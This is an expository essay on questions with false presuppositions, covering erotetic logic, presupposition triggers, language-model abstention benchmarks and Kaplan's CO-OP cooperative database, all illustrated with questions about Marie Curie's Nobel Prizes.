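# Questions with false presuppositions, and when an assistant should answer, correct or decline

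## Questions that take something false for granted

Some questions take for granted something that is not true. "Why did the minister resign?" is one of them if the minister is still in office. Linguists call whatever a speaker treats as settled in this way a *presupposition*, and philosophers have argued since Gottlob Frege's work of 1892 about what happens to a sentence when its presupposition is false. With questions there is a practical side as well, because somebody has to reply. Four questions about the physicist and chemist Marie Curie make useful test cases:

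- (a) When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?
- (b) Did Marie Curie win a third Nobel Prize?
- (c) How many letters did Marie Curie write in 1903?
- (d) When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize?

Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel, and won the 1911 chemistry prize for her work on radium and polonium. The Nobel Prize organisation's question-and-answer page, *Marie Curie*, lists no third prize. So (a) is about the date of an event that never happened. Question (b) is about the same supposed event, but it can be correctly answered "no". Question (c) also has an answer, some whole number, though perhaps nobody knows it. Question (d) is ambiguous because it could be about either prize.

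People who ask (a) and (b) may hold the same false belief, but those who ask (b) leave the third prize open to discussion, while those who ask (a) assume it and ask about the date.

### Answers, presuppositions and corrections

Logicians distinguish a question from the sentence that expresses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* starts from Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's 1976 account, in which a *question* is an abstract thing and an interrogative sentence is notation for it. On that view, (a) and a faithful French translation of (a) express the same question.

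*Direct answer* is a technical term for a statement, true or false, that gives exactly what a question asks for. If somebody asks who was President of the United States in 1978, "Jimmy Carter was" and "Gerald Ford was" are both direct answers, though only the first is true. "Someone over three inches tall was" is also true, but most theorists would not count it as an answer at all, though a few define the term differently. The direct answers to (a) are statements such as "Curie won her third Nobel Prize in 1921", one for each date.

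None of those statements can be true unless Curie won a third prize, so (a) presupposes that she did. A question presupposes a statement when that statement must be true for any direct answer to be true. If the presupposed statement is false, as it is for (a), there is a *presupposition failure*, and the question is a *false-presupposition question*, which many machine-learning papers call a "false-premise question". A question with at least one true direct answer is *sound*. The other three Curie questions are sound, at least on their natural readings.

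"Curie won only two Nobel Prizes" is a true and useful reply to (a), but it doesn't give a date. It is a *corrective answer*, one that denies something the question presupposes. Most theorists follow Belnap and Steel in distinguishing such replies from direct answers.

A question can presuppose something even though it is neither true nor false. Eastern Illinois University's teaching page *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* explains that a question inherits whatever all its direct answers presuppose. Every direct answer to "Why did Rex start the fire?" amounts to "Rex started the fire because…", so the question presupposes that Rex started it. In the page's example of why corrections are needed, a parent asks a child, "Where did you hide the cookies you stole?" If the child could give only direct answers, they would have to name a hiding place or stay silent, and the conversation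 would continue as if the theft were a fact, although nobody had asserted it.

*Accommodation* means accepting, without comment, what a speaker takes for granted. It is usually harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) observes that a speaker can mention "Fred's sister" to people who didn't know Fred had one, and they will simply accept that he does. Someone who answers "1921" to question (a) accommodates a third Nobel Prize in the same way.

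### The words that carry presuppositions

Particular words and constructions bring presuppositions with them, and linguists call these *triggers*. The encyclopedia's entry gives ten classes and describes them as only a small sample. *PROPRES* (2023), a dataset for testing how people and language models handle presuppositions, puts the number of triggers in two standard sources at 27. These are the main ones for present purposes:

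| Trigger | Example | What the example takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | Where is the medal from Curie's third prize? | There was a third prize, with a medal. |
| "Know", "realise" | Did Curie realise that radium was dangerous? | Radium was dangerous. |
| "Stop" | When did Curie stop tutoring children? | Curie used to tutor children. |
| "Again" | Did Curie win again in 1911? | Curie had won before 1911. |
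| Cleft ("it was … who") | Was it Curie who discovered radioactivity? | Somebody discovered radioactivity. |
| Wh-word | Why did Curie move back to Poland? | Curie moved back to Poland. |

Only the first and last of these examples take something false for granted. (Curie had planned to return to Poland, but stayed in France after she met Pierre.) The other four also contain triggers, but what they take for granted is true, so a trigger is not a sign of a mistake.

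The standard test for a presupposition is whether it remains when the sentence is changed, for example by negating it or turning it into a question. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" presupposes that somebody stole the tarts, and also implies that the knave did something illegal. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still presuppose that somebody stole the tarts, but no longer imply that the knave did anything illegal. Linguists call a presupposition's survival under such changes *projection*.

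Likewise, "Curie won her third Nobel Prize in 1921", "Curie did not win her third Nobel Prize in 1921" and "Did Curie win her third Nobel Prize in 1921?" all take for granted a third prize that she never won. Answering a yes-or-no question like the last one with a plain "no" rejects the year but still implies that she won a third prize, so the natural next question is "When did she win it, then?"

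The test has exceptions. A speaker can cancel a presupposition under negation by denying it, as in "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts: there is no knave here", but the same denial makes no sense after the plain statement, as in "It's the knave that stole the tarts, but there is no knave." Sentences with some triggers, such as "too", are also awkward to negate. The encyclopedia's entry therefore recommends trying several kinds of sentence, and *PROPRES* uses five: plain statements, negations, yes-or-no questions, conditionals and sentences with words that express possibility.

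*NOPE* (2021), a collection of naturally occurring presuppositions in English, tested projection with human judgements. In most examples, people thought the presupposed statement followed whether or not the sentence was negated. Exceptions were extremely rare for clefts, noticeable for change-of-state verbs such as "stop", and common for verbs that take a whole clause, a group that deliberately included "think" and "say" alongside "know". So the triggers are a good guide to what a speaker takes for granted, but a program that only scanned a question for them would sometimes find a presupposition the speaker never made.

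### Answer, correct or decline

A respondent who gets question (a) can answer it directly ("in 1921"), correct it ("she won only two, in 1903 and 1911") or *decline*, which means doing neither ("I don't know"). *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark of questions from people looking for information, holds that the right reply is to deny the presupposition, because a question like (a) has no direct answer.

"I don't know" suits question (c), because the respondent lacks information that a complete archive of Curie's letters would supply. As a reply to (a) it is a little misleading, since it suggests that there is a date to be known. No such date exists, so even the best-informed biographer imaginable could not supply one.

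A language model that has never come across a thing may be unable to tell whether the thing doesn't exist or the model just lacks information about it. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, including some about items too new to appear in the documents the models could search. One question asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is four, but the searchable documents stopped at the end of March 2025, and the game's wiki first described the item that July. Gemma 4 31B replied that the documents did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so provided zero points.

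The second model treated a gap in its own information as a false presupposition. Thakur and colleagues call this *premise denial*, and they count it as a failure even when the denial happens to be true, because the model had no grounds for it. They worry most about replies that go to another AI system, which may miss an error that a player who has just seen the armour in the game will notice.

Question (d) has a different fault, which is that it has two plausible readings. Each has a true answer, and a respondent may well know both. The respondent can ask which prize the person means, or just give both dates. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a prompt under which a model should ask only if at least two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give. By that rule, a model should ask if it knows both of Curie's dates and answer "1903" if it knows only about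 the 1903 prize. The prompt offers three actions, to answer, to clarify or to abstain, and none of them fits a correction of (a) well.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge whether it is ambiguous, but when told to answer it, they rarely ask for clarification and almost never refuse.

The line between (a) and (d) is not perfectly sharp. "The Nobel Prize" can suggest that Curie won only one, and someone who asks (d) may believe that, in which case (d) also rests on a mistaken assumption. The answer "Physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911" addresses both problems.

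### What "abstention" covers

Machine-learning researchers tend to use the word *abstention* for any reply that withholds a definite answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the refusal to answer a query. Its forms include refuting the query ("she won only two") and professing a lack of knowledge ("I don't know").

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) scores correcting a false premise the same way as refusing to answer. It contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, with separate categories for false premises, unknown answers and unclear intentions. However, a language model judges each reply only on whether it abstains. The judge's instructions include the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" Saying that leopards have no wings counts as abstaining, and so does replying "I'm sorry but I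 cannot assist you with that."

This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to catch models giving definite answers where they should not, since both replies avoid that fault. But the resulting score cannot show how often a model corrected a false premise or whether its corrections were right. The judge is instructed to ignore accuracy, so a false correction such as "Curie won only one Nobel Prize" would pass. Work from 2026 follows the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same wording about leopards for its judge, and *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) groups false premises with unanswerable and underspecified questions as occasions for abstention.

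Researchers disagree about what counts as abstention. Wen and colleagues exclude replies that reframe the question, which they regard as a failure to follow instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues include replies that point out the mistake and then answer a corrected version of the question. The reply "She won only two; the second was in 1911" is therefore a clear abstention under Kirichenko's definition and a doubtful one under Wen's, although it is probably what most people would want to hear.

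Some evidence suggests that counting premise denials together with admissions of ignorance changes results. Thakur and colleagues scored their models under a strict rule, which counted only admissions of missing knowledge, and a lenient one, which also accepted premise denials. Under both rules, models were readier to admit ignorance when they had access to documents, but the findings about newer models and about models that reason at length before replying depended on the rule. On the strict count, and without documents to search, turning on such reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to admit ignorance. Premise denials most often replaced the lost admissions, a shift the lenient rule would have hidden.

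Refusing a request because it is harmful is a separate matter, although Wen and colleagues put it under the same heading. A model may refuse to explain how to make a poison even when the question is sound and the model is able to answer it correctly, because of what somebody might do with the information. Kirichenko and colleagues left safety refusals out of their benchmark because they wanted to study uncertainty, and none of the Curie questions calls for a safety refusal.

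### Four views of the right reply

Four bodies of work give different advice about question (a). The logic of questions, which Belnap and later Andrzej Wiśniewski formalised, holds that a question needs at least one true direct answer and that the respondent should say so when there is none. The designers of cooperative database systems in the 1970s, such as Jerrold Kaplan, wanted the system to correct the questioner's mistaken beliefs, including some (Kaplan's "presumptions") that are not strictly presuppositions. A third view favours answering anyway, and a fourth favours declining whenever an answer is likely to be wrong. They disagree about whether a false presupposition leaves a question without an answer, an issue that goes back to Bertrand Russell and P. F. Strawson. They also disagree about whether a model's low confidence can be used to detect such questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*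 (2026) doubts that it can, and treats whether an answer is right and whether a question is answerable as separate matters. The remaining disputes are about how often current models challenge a false presupposition, whether checking every presupposition would do more good than harm, and which reply serves the person who asked.

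## The logical view: a question needs at least one true direct answer

In *erotetic logic*, the logic of questions, a question can be answered only if at least one of its direct answers is true. Question (a), about the date of Curie's third Nobel Prize, fails this test. Question (c), about her letters in 1903, passes even if the letters are lost and nobody will ever know the number.

The main attraction of the logical view is that, when a respondent can't answer, its test separates problems with the question from gaps in the respondent's knowledge. The basic idea is also uncontroversial among logicians, who disagree about much else. Pelis (2010) describes how the logician David Harrah sorted the field's assumptions by how widely logicians accept them. Almost all systems include the assumption that every question has a presupposition, which is true if any of the question's direct answers is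 true.

### Why a correction is not a direct answer

Belnap and Steel introduced the idea that a question presupposes whatever must be true for the question to have a true answer. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one President that year.

Belnap and Steel require a direct answer to answer the question "completely, but just completely". A correction such as "Curie won no third prize" gives no date, so they do not count it as a direct answer to (a).

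The definition of presupposition gives another reason not to count the correction as a direct answer to (a). If it did count, (a) would have a true direct answer even though there was no third prize. A third prize would then not be necessary for a true answer, so (a) would not presuppose one and there would be nothing to correct. If the denial of a presupposition always counted as a direct answer, no question could have a false presupposition.

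### Alternatives and a request

Belnap analysed a question as a set of alternatives and a request for a certain kind of selection among them. *Erotetic Logic as a Specification Language for Database Queries* (1987), a master's thesis that simplifies his system for databases, illustrates the analysis with examples. A *whether-question* lists its alternatives, as in "Which should Fred take: FORTRAN, COBOL, C++ or BASIC?" A *which-question* gives a template, such as "x is a car and x is expensive" for "Which cars are expensive?", and anything that makes the template true is a candidate.

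The request determines how many alternatives the respondent should pick, and whether the selection has to be complete. "Which restaurants in Topeka are good?" and "What is a good restaurant in Topeka?" have the same alternatives. But "The Loft and the Amarillo Grill are the only good restaurants in Topeka" is a direct answer only to the first question, because the second calls for just one restaurant.

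For (a), the template is "Curie won her third Nobel Prize in year x", and the request is for one year. Whichever year is filled in, the answer implies that she won a third prize.

### Wiśniewski's definitions

In *Questions and Inferences*, Wiśniewski (2001) sets out *inferential erotetic logic*, which he had been developing since the late 1980s to study how people reason their way to questions. He assumes very little about a question's internal structure. Each question has a set of at least two direct answers, since with fewer there would be nothing to choose between. A question is *sound* if at least one of its direct answers is true and *unsound* if none is, though the question itself is neither true nor false.

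A presupposition, for Wiśniewski, is a statement that every direct answer entails. He describes this as following Belnap, and the two definitions do agree. If every direct answer entails a statement A, then no direct answer can be true while A is false, so A is necessary for a true answer. Conversely, if no direct answer can be true while A is false, then each of them entails A. Wiśniewski's wording is easier to apply, though, because one can look for what the direct answers have in common without knowing which of them is true, or whether any is. (Kaplan's database work starts from Belnap's notion and loosens it.)

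A question with a false presupposition is always unsound, but a question can also be unsound when all its presuppositions are true. An example is "Who let the cat in?" in a formal language with infinitely many names, where each direct answer names one person. Every direct answer entails the presupposition that somebody let the cat in. If none of the names refers to the person who let it in, that presupposition is true but no direct answer is true.

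To deal with such cases, Wiśniewski defines a *prospective presupposition* as one whose truth guarantees that the question has a true direct answer. "Curie won a third Nobel Prize" is a prospective presupposition of (a), provided that the direct answers cover every year in which she could have won it. When a question has a prospective presupposition, a respondent only has to check that statement to know whether the question is sound.

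### Does Jones live in Italy, Spain or Germany?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the question "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" It can be a yes-or-no question, to which "no" is a direct answer. On its other reading, it has exactly three direct answers:

- Jones lives in Italy.
- Jones lives in Spain.
- Jones lives in Germany.

Each of these direct answers entails that Jones lives in Italy, Spain or Germany, so the question presupposes it. The presupposition is also prospective, because if it is true, one of the three answers must be true. The corrective answer is "Jones does not live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany." If Jones lives in France, all three direct answers are false, so the question is unsound, and the corrective answer is true.

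Belnap called a question *safe* if it must have a true direct answer, and *risky* otherwise. The Jones question is risky, but adding "or none of these" makes it safe. The addition gives it a fourth direct answer, "Jones lives in none of the three", so at least one direct answer is true wherever Jones lives. The extended question presupposes only the triviality that he either lives in one of the three countries or doesn't. The reply "none of these", which corrected the original question, is a direct answer to the extended one.

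The request can still leave the question without a true answer. If the person wants to know the *only* country where Jones lives, and he has homes in both Spain and Germany, then "only Italy", "only Spain", "only Germany" and "none of these" are all false. A safe version would need more options.

The simplest safe questions have just two direct answers, a statement and its negation. Leśniewski and Wiśniewski (2001), in *Reducibility of Questions to Sets of Questions*, show that any safe question can be broken down into such yes-or-no questions, whose answers together settle it. Asking about Italy, Spain and Germany separately settles the extended Jones question, since even three noes give the direct answer "none of these". The method fails for the original question because three noes don't give any of its direct answers.

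If the respondent takes as a premise that Jones lives in Italy, Spain or Germany, two yes-or-no questions are enough, because ruling out two countries leaves the third. But suppose that Jones lives in France. A respondent who correctly rules out Italy and Spain will then conclude that he lives in Germany. The reasoning is valid and the findings are true, but the answer is wrong because the premise taken from the question is false. This seems more worrying than a plain guess, since checking the individual findings would not reveal the mistake.

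### How a question arises

Someone who learns that there is a cat in the room, and that somebody let it in, may well ask who did. Wiśniewski's term for this relation is *evocation*. A set of statements X evokes a question if it meets two conditions:

- If all the statements in X are true, at least one of the question's direct answers must be true.
- X does not entail any particular direct answer.

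In other words, the question is sound relative to X, and its answers would be informative. Logicians call the relation in the first condition *multiple-conclusion entailment*. For example, if "Either Andrew, or Paul, or Dorothy let the cat in" is true, then at least one of "Andrew did", "Paul did" and "Dorothy did" must be true, but the sentence doesn't entail any particular one of them.

Whitcomb and Millson (2024), in *Inquiring Attitudes and Erotetic Logic*, trace the definition to work by Belnap in 1969 and Sylvain Bromberger in 1971. They illustrate it with the statement "Fiona is smiling", which evokes the question "Is Fiona happy?" The statement doesn't evoke "Is Fiona smiling?", because it already answers that question. It also doesn't evoke "Is the present king of France smiling?", because it doesn't guarantee that such a king exists.

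The statements in X may be false. Somebody who believes that Curie won three Nobel Prizes, and doesn't know when she won the third, has beliefs that evoke (a). There is nothing wrong with the step from those beliefs to the question. But true statements can evoke only sound questions, so if someone's beliefs evoke an unsound one, at least one of those beliefs must be false. The problem with (a) is therefore the person's false belief about Curie, which giving a date would not correct.

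### Choosing a reply from what one knows

Now let X be what the respondent knows, or what a database records. Assume that X is consistent and that the question has a prospective presupposition. Four steps follow from the definitions:

1. If X entails a direct answer, give it.
2. If X entails that a presupposition is false, correct it, since every direct answer is then false.
3. If X guarantees that there is a true direct answer but doesn't settle which one it is, the question is open. The respondent can look for more information or say "I don't know".
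4. If X settles neither the presupposition nor its denial, ask about the presupposition first.

These cases cannot overlap. For instance, a direct answer entails every presupposition of the question, so a consistent X cannot both entail a direct answer and refute a presupposition. The cases also cover every possibility. If X entails the prospective presupposition, a true direct answer exists, and X either entails one or leaves the question open.

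When X doesn't settle whether the presupposition is true, the respondent can always ask whether it is. The answers to this yes-or-no question are a statement and its negation, so it is safe. Because X also doesn't answer it, X evokes it. Someone who has no idea whether Curie won a third Nobel Prize should put off (a) and find out the answer to (b).

Hintikka (1987), in *The Fallacy of Fallacies*, makes this order a rule. He models inquiry as a game in which an Inquirer questions an Answerer and draws conclusions from the replies. The Answerer may be a person, a computer database or nature. The Inquirer may ask a question only after establishing its presupposition, either from an earlier answer or by deduction. Breaking this rule is one form of what textbooks call the fallacy of many questions, as in "When did you stop beating your wife?" Aristotle's example was asking whether a whole is good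 or bad when part of it is good and part bad. Hintikka argues that the fallacy is a breach of the rules of questioning and was never a mistake in inference.

A rule for the person asking is of limited use to the person replying, because anyone who asks (a) has already broken it. But Hintikka also allows a version of the game in which the Inquirer may ask a question without first establishing its presupposition, as long as the Answerer can deny the presupposition instead of answering. An assistant that takes questions from the public is in the same position as this Answerer, whereas a quiz that accepts only a year gives the player no way to object.

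Whitcomb and Millson consider a related norm for people who wonder about a question without asking anyone. Under this norm, wondering about a question is irrational when your knowledge does not entail all of its presuppositions. They use the norm to show how the logic of questions might connect with recent work on inquiry, and don't try to settle whether it is correct. The norm is strict. Nobody can know that Curie won a third prize, because she didn't, so even someone who read about the prize in a normally reliable encyclopedia would be irrational to wonder when she won it. Whitcomb and Millson add that someone can be irrational in this sense without being to blame.

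### The Curie questions

Suppose the respondent knows that Curie won the 1903 physics prize, the 1911 chemistry prize and no others.

For (a), this knowledge entails that the presupposition is false, so the respondent should correct it. The words "and no others" are essential because a list of two prizes does not entail that there was no third. A respondent who has only the list, with no reason to think it complete, should ask (b) first. Judged by the same procedure, Gemma's reply about copper horse armour in *Minecraft* was right, but Qwen's denial needed a premise that was not in the documents.

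Question (b) has two direct answers, "Curie won a third Nobel Prize" and "Curie did not win a third Nobel Prize". The respondent's knowledge entails the second, which answers (b) with "no" and also corrects (a).

The direct answers to (c) are "Curie wrote no letters in 1903", "Curie wrote one letter in 1903" and so on. One of them has to be true, and nothing in the respondent's knowledge settles which. The question is open, and "I don't know" is an honest reply. (If "none" does not count as a direct answer, then (c) presupposes that she wrote at least one letter, and the respondent needs grounds for believing that too.)

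To answer (d), the respondent first has to decide which prize is meant. Wiśniewski holds that a question with several readings has several formal representations. His definitions apply to each representation separately and don't determine which one the speaker meant. Belnap's notion of a request distinguishes two more readings. If the speaker wants all the dates, the respondent should give both. But a speaker who wants the date of Curie's *only* Nobel Prize presupposes that there was just one, and needs a correction.

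### Where the method runs out

The procedure depends on a set of direct answers, and some questions may not have a definite set. Wiśniewski mentions why-questions and how-questions as the usual examples, and the database thesis leaves both aside. In a later essay for *Asking and Answering* (Cordes, 2021), a collection on theories of questions, he still doubts that every ordinary-language question has a well-defined set, although he thinks his approach can handle some why-questions.

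The test for false presuppositions can still work here. Nobody could list every possible answer to "Why did Curie move back to Poland?", but all of them entail that she moved back, as with the question about Rex and the fire. A respondent who knows she didn't can therefore reject the question. Judging whether one's knowledge entails a direct answer to a sound why-question is much harder, because that depends on how much explanation is enough.

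What counts as an answer can also depend on who is asking. Hintikka points out that "the richest man in town" doesn't help someone who asks who robbed the bank but doesn't know who the richest man is. The same answer might fully satisfy one of the man's neighbours.

A deeper difficulty is that what counts as a direct answer is partly a matter of choice. In Cordes's collection, Wiśniewski does not count "No one" as a direct answer to "Who let the cat in?" Floris Roelofsen, in the same collection, suggests that questions with words like "who" and "where" do not rule out negative answers, so "Nowhere" would be an acceptable answer to "Where is god?" If "never" were likewise a direct answer to (a), the question would be safe and there would be no presupposition failure. Rival theories such as partition semantics and inquisitive semantics define answers differently again.

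Even yes-or-no questions raise this problem. Whitcomb and Millson classify "Is the present king of France bald?" as unsound, because they take both "he is bald" and "he is not bald" to require a king. If the negative answer meant only "it is not the case that there is a bald king of France", it would be true and the question would be sound. One can use erotetic logic to work out what follows from either reading, but choosing between them requires looking at what the sentences mean and how people use them.

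Inconsistent information causes a different problem. A database might have one table that gives Curie two Nobel Prizes and another that gives her three. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so this database entails both that she won her third prize in 1921 and that she won it in 1922. Meheus (1999), in *Erotetic Arguments from Inconsistent Premises*, notes that every question is then sound relative to the information, but none is informative, so no question arises. That is clearly wrong, because in practice a contradiction is a very good reason to ask questions. Meheus instead uses a logic that works from the statements likely to survive once someone resolves the contradiction.

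Evocation is also a poor guide to which questions are worth asking. "Fiona is smiling" evokes "Did Marie Curie win a third Nobel Prize?", since that is a safe question that the statement doesn't answer. In *Sieving Out Relevant and Efficient Questions*, De Clercq and Verhoeven (2004) criticise Wiśniewski's definitions for letting in irrelevant and inefficient questions, and they too propose changing the underlying logic. This matters less for a respondent who already has a question, because they only need to check that question's presupposition.

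Finally, the definitions concern what X entails, which may be far more than anyone has noticed. A respondent can know that Curie won exactly two Nobel Prizes, hear question (a), and start searching for the date of the third without connecting the two. Meheus (2001), in *Adaptive Logics for Question Evocation*, calls this the problem of logical omniscience. She also points out that no general test can confirm every case of evocation. Showing that a question is open means showing that no direct answer follows from X, and no mechanical method can do this in every case in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Particular cases are often easy, since describing one situation in which X is true and an answer is false shows that the answer does not follow.

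## The cooperative view: correct the questioner's mistaken belief

Suppose people can search a university's records by typing questions in English. A user asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system replies "nil", meaning that it found nobody. The user then asks whether anyone failed the course ("no") and how many people passed it ("zero"). The user has to ask a fourth question, whether the university offered CIS500 that spring, to learn that it didn't.

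All four replies are correct. The exchange is an invented example from Kaplan's 1978 paper *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, which discusses how databases should reply to questions in ordinary language. He called it *stonewalling* to give narrow, accurate replies that ignore what the questioner believes and wants to find out. He thought most natural-language systems of the time did this, because their designers assumed that a correct direct answer was always cooperative.

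The example became standard. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) gives a version in which a student first hears that no one passed, and may conclude that the course is very hard. The student already believed falsely that the course took place, and the true answer may add a second false belief.

### How a true answer can mislead

The designers of cooperative systems took their standard from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. He described this *cooperative principle* with four maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation), and be clear and brief (manner).

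Listeners use these maxims to infer more than a speaker literally says. Gaasterland and colleagues give the example "No employees own red cars". A listener will infer that some employees own cars of other colours, since a speaker who knew that no employee owned any car should have said so. Linguists call this a *scalar implicature*. Similarly, "nobody got an F in CIS500" suggests that somebody took CIS500.

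Aravind Joshi, who worked with Kaplan at the University of Pennsylvania, therefore strengthened the maxim of quality. In his version, a speaker should avoid saying anything that may lead the listener to infer something the speaker believes to be false. This rule applies even to questions that contain no mistake. Suppose someone who believes that most associate professors have tenure asks whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, but he doesn't have tenure. Bonnie Webber, another Pennsylvania researcher, wanted a system to reply "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure", because a plain "yes" would give the questioner a new false belief.

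### Presumptions

Kaplan argues from the convention that a questioner should leave the respondent a choice of direct answers, meaning that more than one could be true as far as the questioner knows.

Every direct answer to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" entails that John has a weekly lesson. Someone who believed he had none would think every direct answer false and would have no reason to ask. The respondent can therefore infer that the questioner does not believe that John has no weekly lesson. So far, this account is Belnap's notion of presupposition with a rule of conversation added.

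But the same reasoning works for "Did Sandy pass the prelims (preliminary exams)?" "Yes" entails that Sandy took them, while "no" does not, because people who never took an exam didn't pass it either. So under the definition from the logic of questions, the question does not presuppose that Sandy took the prelims. Yet someone who believed that Sandy hadn't taken them would already know the answer was "no" and would have no reason to ask.

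Kaplan calls a statement a *presumption* of a question if all of its direct answers entail it, or all but one. Every presupposition is a presumption, but many presumptions are not presuppositions. The difference lies in what remains when the statement is false:

| Question | What it presumes | Direct answer that can still be true |
|---|---|---|
| What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson? | John has a weekly piano lesson. | None |
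| Did Sandy pass the prelims? | Sandy took the prelims. | "No" |
| How many Bloody Marys did Bill drink at the banquet? | The banquet had hard liquor. | "Zero" |
| Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners? | Some departments sell knives. | "None" |

Only the piano question presupposes what is listed beside it. The other three have a true direct answer even when the presumption is false, and a logician would find nothing wrong with them. Kaplan holds that the respondent should still correct the mistake. If no department sells knives, "none" is a true answer, but "No departments sell knives" is better, because a respondent who says only "none" implicitly confirms that knives are on sale somewhere in the shop.

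The questioner also loses no information by hearing the correction instead of the direct answer. If no department sells knives, then no department sells both knives and sharpeners, so the questioner can work out the direct answer from the correction. The direct answer, "none", leaves open whether any department sells knives. The case for correcting is therefore stronger here than for the piano question, which has no true direct answer.

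With the wider notion, system designers also don't need to settle the disagreement among logicians about what counts as a direct answer. Even if "never" is a direct answer to question (a), about the date of Curie's third Nobel Prize, all the other direct answers entail that she won a third, so (a) still presumes that she did. Either way, the respondent should say that she won only two.

Kaplan introduces a loaded question as one that shows that the questioner believes something false, but his reasoning establishes only that the questioner doesn't reject it. Someone who asks whether Sandy passed may have no idea whether Sandy took the exam. Kaplan's definition shows this when applied to question (b), "Did Marie Curie win a third Nobel Prize?" When a question has two direct answers, anything that either answer entails is a presumption, so (b) presumes both that Curie won a third prize and that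 she didn't, and nobody believes both. The definition picks out things about which the questioner is either undecided or mistaken. A correction is useful in either case, but a reply that began "You seem to think that…" would sometimes misstate what the questioner believes.

### How CO-OP finds the false presumption

Kaplan admits that his definition does not tell a programmer how to compute a question's presumptions. Some presumptions depend on general knowledge. Gaasterland and colleagues give the example "Did it rain yesterday?", to which one might reply that there were no clouds. To give that reply, a system has to know that rain comes from clouds and choose this explanation over many others.

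Kaplan limited the problem to databases and looked for presumptions in the wording of the question. Some inferences need only knowledge of the language. A program can infer from "John doesn't know that the Beatles broke up" that the Beatles broke up, if its dictionary entry for "know" includes the rule that what follows is true. Kaplan calls such inferences *language-driven* and contrasts them with *domain-driven* ones, which require facts about the subject. A program that uses only language-driven inferences can work with a new database without a description of its subject.

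His system, CO-OP, proceeds as follows:

1. It turns the question into a graph. Each point in the graph is a set of things that the question mentions, and each line is a relation between two sets.
2. It runs the whole graph as a query on the database.
3. If the query finds anything, CO-OP gives the result and does no further checking.
4. If the query finds nothing, CO-OP runs each connected part of the graph as a query of its own.
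5. If one or more parts also find nothing, it reports the smallest of them.

Kaplan's example is "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" Its graph has four sets in a chain: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics (a set with one member). A part of the graph is *connected* if the relations link all of its sets without going through a set outside it. For example, "students" and "Fs" form a connected part, but "students" and "courses" do not, because they are linked only through "Fs".

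Here are some invented records to try it on. The university also has a Linguistics department, which currently gives no courses.

| Student | Grade | Course | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | F | CIS500 | Computer Science |
| Ben | B | CIS500 | Computer Science |
| Ana | A | HIS210 | History |

The full query finds nothing. The graph has nine smaller connected parts, which CO-OP then tests:

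| Connected part | What the records contain |
|---|---|
| Students | Ana, Ben |
| Fs | One |
| Courses | CIS500, HIS210 |
| Linguistics | The department |
| Students that got Fs | Ana |
| Fs in courses | One, in CIS500 |
| Linguistics courses | Nothing |
| Students that got Fs in courses | Ana, in CIS500 |
| Fs in Linguistics courses | Nothing |

"Fs in Linguistics courses" and the smaller phrase within it, "Linguistics courses," both match nothing. The larger phrase fails because the smaller one does, so CO-OP reports the smaller failure by answering, "I don't know of any Linguistics courses." Reporting the larger failure would still be stonewalling, because it would suggest that there were Linguistics courses in which everybody did well.

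Suppose the department does give a course, but only Ben took it, and he got a B. Then "Linguistics courses" succeeds and only "Fs in Linguistics courses" fails. The reply would be "I don't know of any Fs in Linguistics courses", which is barely more informative than "none". That is appropriate, because the questioner has made no mistake worth mentioning.

For this kind of question, it is safe to skip the checks whenever the query finds something. If the query returns a student, that student got an F in a Linguistics course, so there are students, Fs, Linguistics courses and everything else in the table of nine. A successful query therefore takes no extra time. The test for a false presumption is just another query, so the database needs no new machinery.

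The tests also depend on the user's wording, since a different phrasing produces a different graph and therefore different presumptions. Kaplan counts this as an advantage because the correction will use terms the person understands. Kaplan also aimed for portability, which is mentioned in the title of a later article, *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (Kaplan, 1982).

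### A session on a working database

Kaplan tried CO-OP on a database that the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) used to track its computer users, projects and research sponsors. His paper gives an abridged session with an imaginary user, the head of a computer science department who hopes to find money for research on mass storage.

The department head first asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage, and CO-OP replies that it doesn't know of any projects in mass storage. The department head then asks who sponsors research in computer science, and CO-OP replies, "I don't know of anyone that sponsors research in computer science." The projects were missing in the first case and the sponsors in the second, and CO-OP reported the appropriate part of each graph.

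After getting a list of research areas and the sponsors of one of them, the department head asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. The answer is nothing, but this time CO-OP has no mistaken belief to correct, because each part of the question is sound on its own. NASA Headquarters and the area both exist, and both have projects. CO-OP gives the negative answer and adds a list of everything that NASA Headquarters does sponsor, in case it helps.

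Finally, the department head asks, "Who is the contact at Nasa Headquarters?" The wording implies that there is only one contact, but there is one for each project, and CO-OP prints them all with their projects, without comment. Kaplan calls this *sloppy reference* and says that the system tolerates it. The case is very similar to question (d), where a respondent can give the dates of both of Curie's prizes. The department head can see from the list that there are several contacts, so an explicit objection ("there is more than one contact") would add little.

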